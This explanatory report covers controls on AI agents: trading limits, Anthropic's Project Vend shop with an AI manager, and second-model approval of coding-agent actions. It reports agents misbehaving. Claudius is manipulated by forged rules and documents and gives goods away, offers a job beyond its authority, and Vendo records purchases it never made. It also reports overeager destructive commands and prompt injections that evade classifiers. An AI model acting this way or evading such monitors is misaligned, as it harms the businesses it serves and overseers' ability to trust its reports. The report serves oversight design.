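Prompts have not worked well as limits on trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 500 agents that traded with borrowed money, mostly in practice accounts. An exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, such a position when losses have nearly used up the trader's deposit. The developers prompted the agents to calculate and state how far the price was from the liquidation point before they traded. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions were no smaller. Liquidation was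 more common among agents that stated the distance (5.8%) than among those that did not (1.2%). Stating the distance may not have caused this, because agents with aggressive strategies may have stated it more often.

Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average return by 0.39 percentage points, mainly by avoiding very large losses. The agents would still have lost money overall. The exit has to be part of the same order as the trade. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without exits.

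Small edits to a prompt can also change its effect. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph to the first. The share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. When 3,505 agents later traded real cryptocurrency, the developers kept the hard limits on trade size outside the model. The agents' credentials let them place trades but not withdraw money or change settings.

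*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes similar limits in the software of an agent that trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The code caps each trade, the total at risk and the amount at risk on any one event. It also closes positions after a set loss and stops opening new ones if the whole account falls too far. The caps on totals address a gap in AgenticAITA's hard gates, which check each trade separately.

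Xia and colleagues also conclude that safety controls belong outside the model's reasoning. They note that some prototypes use a language model to translate a written policy into code, which brings the model's unpredictability back into the rules. They advise testing the translated rules against a fixed set of cases.

Limits in an agent's software protect a customer only while that software runs unchanged, and the customer may switch to an agent without limits. A broker's limit applies to both agents. Of the 215 open-source options projects that Wang and Saxena found, 136 mention Alpaca, so Alpaca's ban on unprotected options covers any of them that trade there, regardless of how careful their code is. Payment systems already apply transaction limits and fraud checks to every payer, human or AI, as Wang and Saxena noted in their review of academic trading designs.

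Brokers may not supervise the agents they allow to trade. Robinhood lets customers give an agent a separate account with its own funds and pause its trading at any time, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). But Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that the agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to, and that the customer is responsible for the result. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set credit and capital limits, but these may not reflect how much an options order can lose.

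The limit on the largest acceptable loss should therefore sit at the broker. The agent's software is a better place for tighter limits that depend on the strategy, and the prompt should hold only preferences that the agent can ignore without serious harm. Wang and Saxena likewise want the main controls at the point where the broker receives the order. They recommend that brokers:

- allow agents to open only positions with a finite maximum loss, unless the customer gives a separate approval that the agent cannot grant;
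- calculate the maximum loss before sending an order, and reject the order if the loss exceeds the account's cap;
- ask for confirmation through a channel the agent does not control, showing the exact order and the broker's own figure for the maximum loss;
- keep the agent's account from drawing on the customer's main account;
- restrict the price, size and frequency of orders, with tighter limits as an option nears its expiry date.

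They also tell developers to keep position sizes and loss limits in ordinary code, and to test agents against manipulated information in a practice account before release.

A finite loss can still be large. If the agent in the earlier example sold only the $100 put and set aside enough cash to buy the shares, it could lose $9,900. The cap on the amount is therefore more important than the ban on unlimited losses.

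### When a limit is too tight

One of Wang and Saxena's recommendations could block sensible trades. They want brokers to calculate the maximum loss for each half of a combined position as well as for the whole, in case only one half goes through. Applied literally with a $1,000 cap, this would reject the protected position that can lose only $400, because the put it sells could lose $9,900 alone. A better solution is to send both halves as a single order, as the open-source project alpaca-options-agent does. Its fixed code selects and checks the trades, and the language model can only decline them.

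TradeGauntlet shows that tightening a limit can quickly increase the disruption to legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues tested their cap on simple programs with legitimate tasks. A cap of twice the reference depth had almost no effect on two programs that were filling large orders gradually. When the researchers halved the cap, one program completed 20 percentage points less of its order and the other 8 points less. The stricter cap also shut out the larger market makers almost entirely.

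The rule on cancellations is harsh on market makers because they constantly replace their offers as prices change. In one-hour sessions, the full aggregate gate cut a large market maker's trading from about 301 lots to 74. The rule also blocks every kind of new order while it is in force, so an agent could cancel its waiting offers but not sell what it already held. The gate could therefore trap the agent in a losing position unless it exempts trades that shrink the position.

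The drop in trading volume can also overstate the harm a cap does. Under the looser cap, a patient market maker traded 31% less but had no detectable change in profit, and it held smaller positions on average. A firm that judged the cap by volume alone might remove a limit that was reducing risk at little cost.

For options, the choice of what to limit matters as much as how tight the limit is. A limit of one sold put would reject two protected positions that could lose $800 in total, but would allow a single unprotected put that could lose $9,900. A $1,000 limit on the maximum loss of the whole position would allow the two protected positions and reject the unprotected put.

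## An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper: Anthropic's Project Vend

A broker can calculate the most an options order could lose and reject it in code. Many of a shopkeeper's decisions are harder to write as a formula, because the same refund may be fair to one customer and a waste of money on another. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried leaving this kind of judgement to an AI manager, which it put in charge of the AI agent running a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic doubts that the manager was the reason.

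### A shopkeeper that rarely refused

Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Claudius lost money. Anthropic reported that employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and that it let many other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and pricing them below cost. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

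Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. The company suggested stronger instructions, better search tools and a system for keeping customer records.

### The manager's targets and powers

The second phase added all of these and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the podcast Latent Space that Claudius had not been prioritizing the shop's finances, so the team wanted another agent to keep track of it. They instructed the new agent to put profit first. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), both agents ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4 at first and later Sonnet 4.5.

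Seymour Cash, the manager, had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message there, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its own approval for all financial decisions, and banned prices with a margin below 50%. If margin means profit as a share of the price, an item that cost $2 had to sell for at least $4. The message also understated the revenue still needed by about $64, an arithmetic error that ordinary code would have avoided.

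The approval rule resembled maker-checker, but it relied on Claudius to request approval. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It didn't mention that the manager would have to approve the offer until another employee objected.

Code could have blocked any sale that broke the margin rule, because the inventory system recorded what each item had cost, but Anthropic doesn't describe any code that did this. Hats with the shop's logo sold at a loss of about 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the rule was in force then.

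### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic reported these changes after the manager arrived:

| Concession to customers | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many:

share refused = 1 ÷ (1 + 8) = 11%

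Refusing one request in nine would not by itself reduce discounts by 80%. Either the manager refused discounts much more often than other requests, or Claudius proposed fewer of them. Anthropic does not break down the requests by type, so its figures don't show which happened. The manager's miss rate can't be calculated from them either, because some of the refunds it approved may have been fair.

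The rise in refunds could easily have outweighed the savings on discounts. On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $5 and a full refund costs it $20, so one unnecessary refund cancels the savings from refusing four such discounts. Anthropic noted that refunds and credits gave up the revenue entirely, but it published no dollar totals for any of the four concessions. It concluded that the business may have started making money despite the manager.

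Andon Labs' founders described on Latent Space how Claudius persuaded the manager to allow discounts. The manager would first insist on a margin. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and the manager would make an exception. After enough messages, the two agents usually agreed.

### Conversations that ran all night

Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had been talking all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the manager celebrated almost 13 hours of work that had taken the shop from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" of sales on four continents. Claudius replied with even more elaborate praise.

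Petersson guessed that both agents remained helpful assistants underneath their instructions, and that as they talked for hours, their own messages filled the text the model was working from and crowded out information about the shop. Anthropic compared the conversations to a "spiritual bliss" pattern it had already described in its safety documentation for the Claude 4 models, and eventually stopped them with firmer instructions.

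Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) shows how such language can affect a manager's work. It describes an unnamed vending business in which a CEO agent managed two operations agents. In the published excerpts, both roles run on Claude Sonnet 4. When customers wanted refunds and the human staff who handled them were slow to respond, the CEO agent wrote repeatedly of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs found that agents stopped using their tools efficiently in extreme cases of this kind, which would make a checker of little use in a real emergency.

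### What else changed

The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The manager's message about third-quarter targets suggests that it was already at work before October. But Anthropic kept changing the shop throughout this period, and several of the other changes could have increased profits without a manager:

| Change | How it could have helped |
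|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | Better judgement about suppliers and prices |
| Purchase costs always visible | Fewer accidental sales below cost |
| A web browser and compulsory price checks | More realistic prices and delivery times |
| Payment links | Customers could pay before the shop ordered their goods |
| Customer records | Fewer lost orders and details |
| A separate agent for branded goods | Claudius could concentrate on food and drink |
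| Staff grew tired of asking for deals | Fewer requests to refuse |

Anthropic ranked the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes. Claudius's instructions required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering each new product request. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more accurate. Anthropic said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". Anthropic thought the AI manager, however, hadn't helped much and might have been a hindrance.

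The agent for branded goods, Clothius, did better, which Anthropic attributed partly to the clear separation between its role and Claudius's. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and stress balls but did not check Claudius's decisions, so this was a division of labour rather than a separation of duties.

Anthropic based its ranking on the judgement of people who watched the shop closely, not on a controlled comparison. To isolate the manager's effect, Anthropic would have needed two similar shops with the same model, tools and procedures, and a manager in only one. An easier test would be to send Claudius's past requests to the manager, a different company's model and a simple margin rule, then compare their decisions with those of an experienced shopkeeper.

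### The Wall Street Journal trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern of the Journal described the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima.

Claudius first worked alone, running on Sonnet 3.7, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. One of them told Claudius that it had broken a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

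After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager, Seymour Cash. The manager ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices. Then a journalist gave Claudius forged documents in which a board had suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and stopped sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the manager, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

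The trial doesn't show whether the manager delayed the collapse, because the model changed at the same time and the journalists had already had a week's practice. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can work from at once, had filled up. That could explain why Claudius lost track of its instructions, but even a manager with unlimited memory could not have told from Claudius's message whether the board's decision was real.

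The manager had learned about its suspension from Claudius, the agent it supervised. If Claudius was wrong, its report passed the error on to the manager with a colleague's endorsement. The manager needed to confirm the suspension with Andon Labs, which ran the system, through a channel that neither Claudius nor its customers could write to. A better design would keep the manager's authority in a setting that only Andon Labs could change, so that no Slack message could suspend it.

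Andon Labs' report shows the same weakness in an ordinary business decision. A customer suggested selling gym memberships, and an operations agent told the CEO agent that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk". Before anyone had contacted the gym, the CEO agent repeated both claims as reasons to go ahead.

### How the manager fares on the four tests

Andon Labs reported that in months of operation, no operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep the CEO agent. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent has little reason to defy a manager that approves eight requests in nine, and the forged board decision removed the manager's authority without any defiance by Claudius. Anthropic had also let Claudius run the vote to choose the manager's name. An employee called Mihir won, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. The project's human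 overseers had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash.

The manager relied too much, though not entirely, on Claudius for evidence. It sometimes wrote to employees directly, and it quoted revenue to the cent, so it may have had access to sales data. But when Claudius described a customer's hardship, Anthropic's account does not show the manager checking the claim elsewhere.

The manager also fails the test on reward, because its instructions and targets were to increase sales and profit, which gave it a reason to approve doubtful sales. But this conflict probably wasn't the shop's main problem. Most of the manager's known mistakes cost the business money, so a stricter pursuit of profit would have prevented some of them. Anthropic blamed many of both agents' mistakes on their tendency to be helpful, which seems to have influenced them more than the written targets did.

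The clearest result is that the manager had many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributed to their common model. An employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Neither agent saw a problem, and the manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out differently. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. One shop can't show how much the two agents agreed because of shared training and how much because of hours of conversation. Finding out would take controlled experiments on how agents influence each other.

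### The person who placed the orders

A human check on purchases was more dependable. In the second phase, Claudius could research products, but a person had to pay for them. Andon Labs reported that some customers copied an employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks to them for $5 each. Nobody bought the MacBooks, because a human had to complete the purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million.

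The person at this step had a credit card that the agent could not use, and they could judge the request without relying on the agent's enthusiasm. But the check covered only purchases, not discounts, refunds and giveaways, which were the decisions the AI manager handled badly.

Andon Labs also ran separate oversight agents that looked for misconduct and reported it in real time. They had no sales target, so in that respect they were more independent than Seymour Cash. However, they could only raise an alarm, and they read short stretches of conversation to save money. Andon Labs acknowledged that the oversight agents often could not tell whether an agent's statements were true.

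### What Andon Labs did with the role in 2026

Andon Labs kept Seymour Cash but gave it different work. The founders told Latent Space that by June 2026 Seymour Cash was developing new products, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. They saw less need for a manager to restrain Claudius because newer models had become better at quoting sensible prices.

By then the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. In one case, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until it had placed the order. The veto was only a message, so it could not block the purchase. Requiring a code from Seymour Cash at checkout would have done so.

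In the company's newer businesses, the strategy agent has the title of chief executive. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), each business has a lead agent, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April, an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Neither article mentions an AI agent that can veto the lead agent's decisions.

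Reports differ on how much humans check Luna. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna said that most of its decisions needed no prior approval and that it turned to "the Board" when stuck, though an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. In September an SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000.

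In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but humans had the final say. They reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, added that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. The shop's first two workers had contracts with Andon Labs, so the company had its own legal reasons to check.

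Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, received a lease, a budget and full operational authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They knew the kitchen and could have caught these mistakes quickly if Mona had needed their approval before ordering a new ingredient.

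Fortune's staff tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, before a conference in June. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, doing better than Claudius had with the Journal's journalists, though this was a single attempt. It also recorded that it had bought items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before the event. A manager that relied on Vendo's notes would have thought the work was finished.

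In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other companies hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. An agent with banking access no longer needs a person to place its orders, as one did for Claudius. A company that uses Pion could restore part of the protection that person provided by asking its bank to cap the agent's payments and require a human to approve any payment to a new supplier.

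## Coding agents whose actions a second model approves

A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, whereas the person who paid for Claudius's orders had only occasional purchases to judge. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network, and its users approved nearly everything. In March 2026 Anthropic began letting a second model make these decisions, and in April OpenAI added a similar reviewer to its coding agent, Codex. In Anthropic's largest test, the second model stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 14%.

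### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, which its *How we contain Claude across products* says appeared within weeks of adopting this kind of check.

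Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users' responses to plans are better evidence of how carefully they review. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users will refuse when they have something worth reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, notes that researchers know little about whether people who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

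Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without the user's approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't make its effects clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the request told the user too little, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people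 who keep approving requests may be tired or in a hurry, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

Anthropic first tried to reduce requests with a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can change the project's files but can't reach the internet. This cut requests by 84%. But programmers must configure a sandbox for each new tool, and much ordinary work needs the network.

### How auto mode checks an action

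In Claude Code's auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier approves the agent's actions. Anthropic released the mode as a research preview in March 2026, and its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan.

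The software first sorts each action into one of three groups:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers keep a history of these files and can review the changes later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, network requests, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and the launch of helper agents.

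The second group is subject to surveillance instead of a veto, which saves time on the most routine work. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest permission rules, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The user's rules forbidding an action still apply as hard gates.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent has issued. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Claudius won discounts from its manager through this kind of persuasion. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans these results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

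Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of commands, it can't always tell what an action is based on. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic tested two alternatives. When it included the agent's messages and the results of commands, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When it instead withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

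The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, covering actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, running untrusted code, and skipping the usual reviews on shared systems. It must then decide whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

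The classifier makes its decision in up to two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the classifier allows it; otherwise, a second stage begins in which the classifier reviews the same material, reasons through the case, and gives a final answer. Most actions need only the first stage, so the check is usually fast and uses little compute.

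When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead. Anthropic intends the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

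### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also reverses some correct blocks, raising the miss rate on overeager actions by about ten percentage points. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were overeager (an invented figure), the second stage would prevent about 810 false blocks and let through roughly one more overeager action.

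That exchange looks poor if the extra action deletes a company's database, because after a false block the agent usually just has to try again. But with 850 false blocks, the agent would much more often reach the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code would then ask the user to approve more actions, and the user would approve nearly all of them.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterward, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

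In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off every check, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads each request.

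### The comparison with human reviewers

In August Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people read permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

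The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

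Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, raising the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The errors were somewhat correlated. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Reducing the number of requests would therefore still leave a weak human check.

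The experiment may understate how carefully people review commands. The testers had nothing at stake, and a developer protecting a live database might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not apply to cases where the harm depends on what the user meant. The 52 overeager actions from March were closer to those cases.

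Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this experiment, but the 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, although Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Gusto, a payroll company, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions.

Auto mode also lets agents work for longer. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. If a company moved from one supervised agent to twenty running overnight, its agents could still attempt that many.

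Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, that would explain some of the difference. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

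### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without approval. It must request approval to do anything more, such as use the network. A person used to answer these requests, but in OpenAI's Auto-review system a separate Codex agent does. OpenAI describes this in its *Auto-review* documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same.

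Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explained why OpenAI separated the roles. The main agent has been optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the proposed action should run, so it has less incentive to approve it. A separate reviewer is also easier to test.

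OpenAI gives its reviewer more to read than Anthropic does:

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's commands | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of commands | No | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |
| Power to look things up | None described | Yes, without changing anything |

The Codex reviewer can therefore look up facts that Anthropic's classifier has to infer, such as who owns a file. The drawback is that it also reads text that the main agent wrote and text that an outsider may have planted. It can guard well against the main agent's misleading claims by checking them against the files, but OpenAI notes that it rarely does so.

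A denial in Codex works much as it does in Claude Code. The main agent receives the reason and must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is stricter than maker-checker in a bank, where the second person's approval is normally enough.

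Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 (99%) and denied 7.
- After the 7 denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

With manual approval, a person would have received all 720 requests. Auto-review reduced that to 3, consistent with OpenAI's estimate that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the numbers depend on how a firm sets up its sandbox.

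Because of the sandbox, 93% of the actions never went to a reviewer. The sandbox is also a fixed boundary that an agent cannot change by arguing. OpenAI advises firms that see too many routine requests to adjust this boundary before they loosen the reviewer's policy.

The 99% approval rate can't show whether the reviewer's decisions were right. To measure usability, OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that its staff had already approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. But people approve nearly everything, so a high rate of agreement with them is easy to reach. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer rejected may have been dangerous actions that the staff should not have approved.

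OpenAI's tests on harmful actions are more useful. The reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour and 0.7% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run code or steal data. When attacks that deleted or altered data were added, the miss rate for prompt injections rose to 9.8%, although the researchers considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter. On the hard version of a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer missed 3.9% of cases. The scoring there was more lenient because the reviewer passed if it rejected any action in a sequence, even though an earlier action might already have done damage.

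OpenAI's 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% are both figures for overeager actions, but the difference doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer. OpenAI invented its cases and published no sample size, whereas Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. Invented cases tend to be clearer because their writers know what the danger is.

Cursor, another coding tool, makes a similar reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak reported in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own developers, plus artificial dangerous cases, but published no miss rate. They also ran the same cases repeatedly, and when the results were split, such as six allowed and four blocked, they usually concluded that the reviewer's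 instructions were unclear and tightened them.

### Outside tests, and what remains for people

Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of these tests on their own products, and both profit when customers leave agents running longer. Three outside groups have also tested auto mode, two of them working with Anthropic.

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement because the total includes attacks that Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier.

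Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the classifier had little left to block and the result is mainly evidence about the models. The test provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, from 19% with full access to 5.8%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

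*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts and 253 actions, found that auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to the different kind of task.

The programmer Simon Willison has criticised auto mode since its launch. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he objected that AI-based protection can give different answers to the same question, and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. After the August experiment, he accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier does better than people who must constantly approve requests. However, he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims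 about prompt injection.

Willison's two positions are consistent. A classifier is a good replacement for a tired person clicking "approve" but a poor one for a sandbox. If an agent has no password for the company's live database, it can't delete the data even if the classifier wrongly approves the deletion. OpenAI likewise warns that its reviewer doesn't guarantee security, because testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

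Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. An ordinary permission request may not be enough for this, since even fresh testers in the experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Users appear to give plans more thought, so a company could ask them to approve the whole change before the agent starts. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. For example, a request to delete a database could state whether a backup exists and when somebody last tested it.

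## When the checking agent shares the weaknesses of the agent it checks

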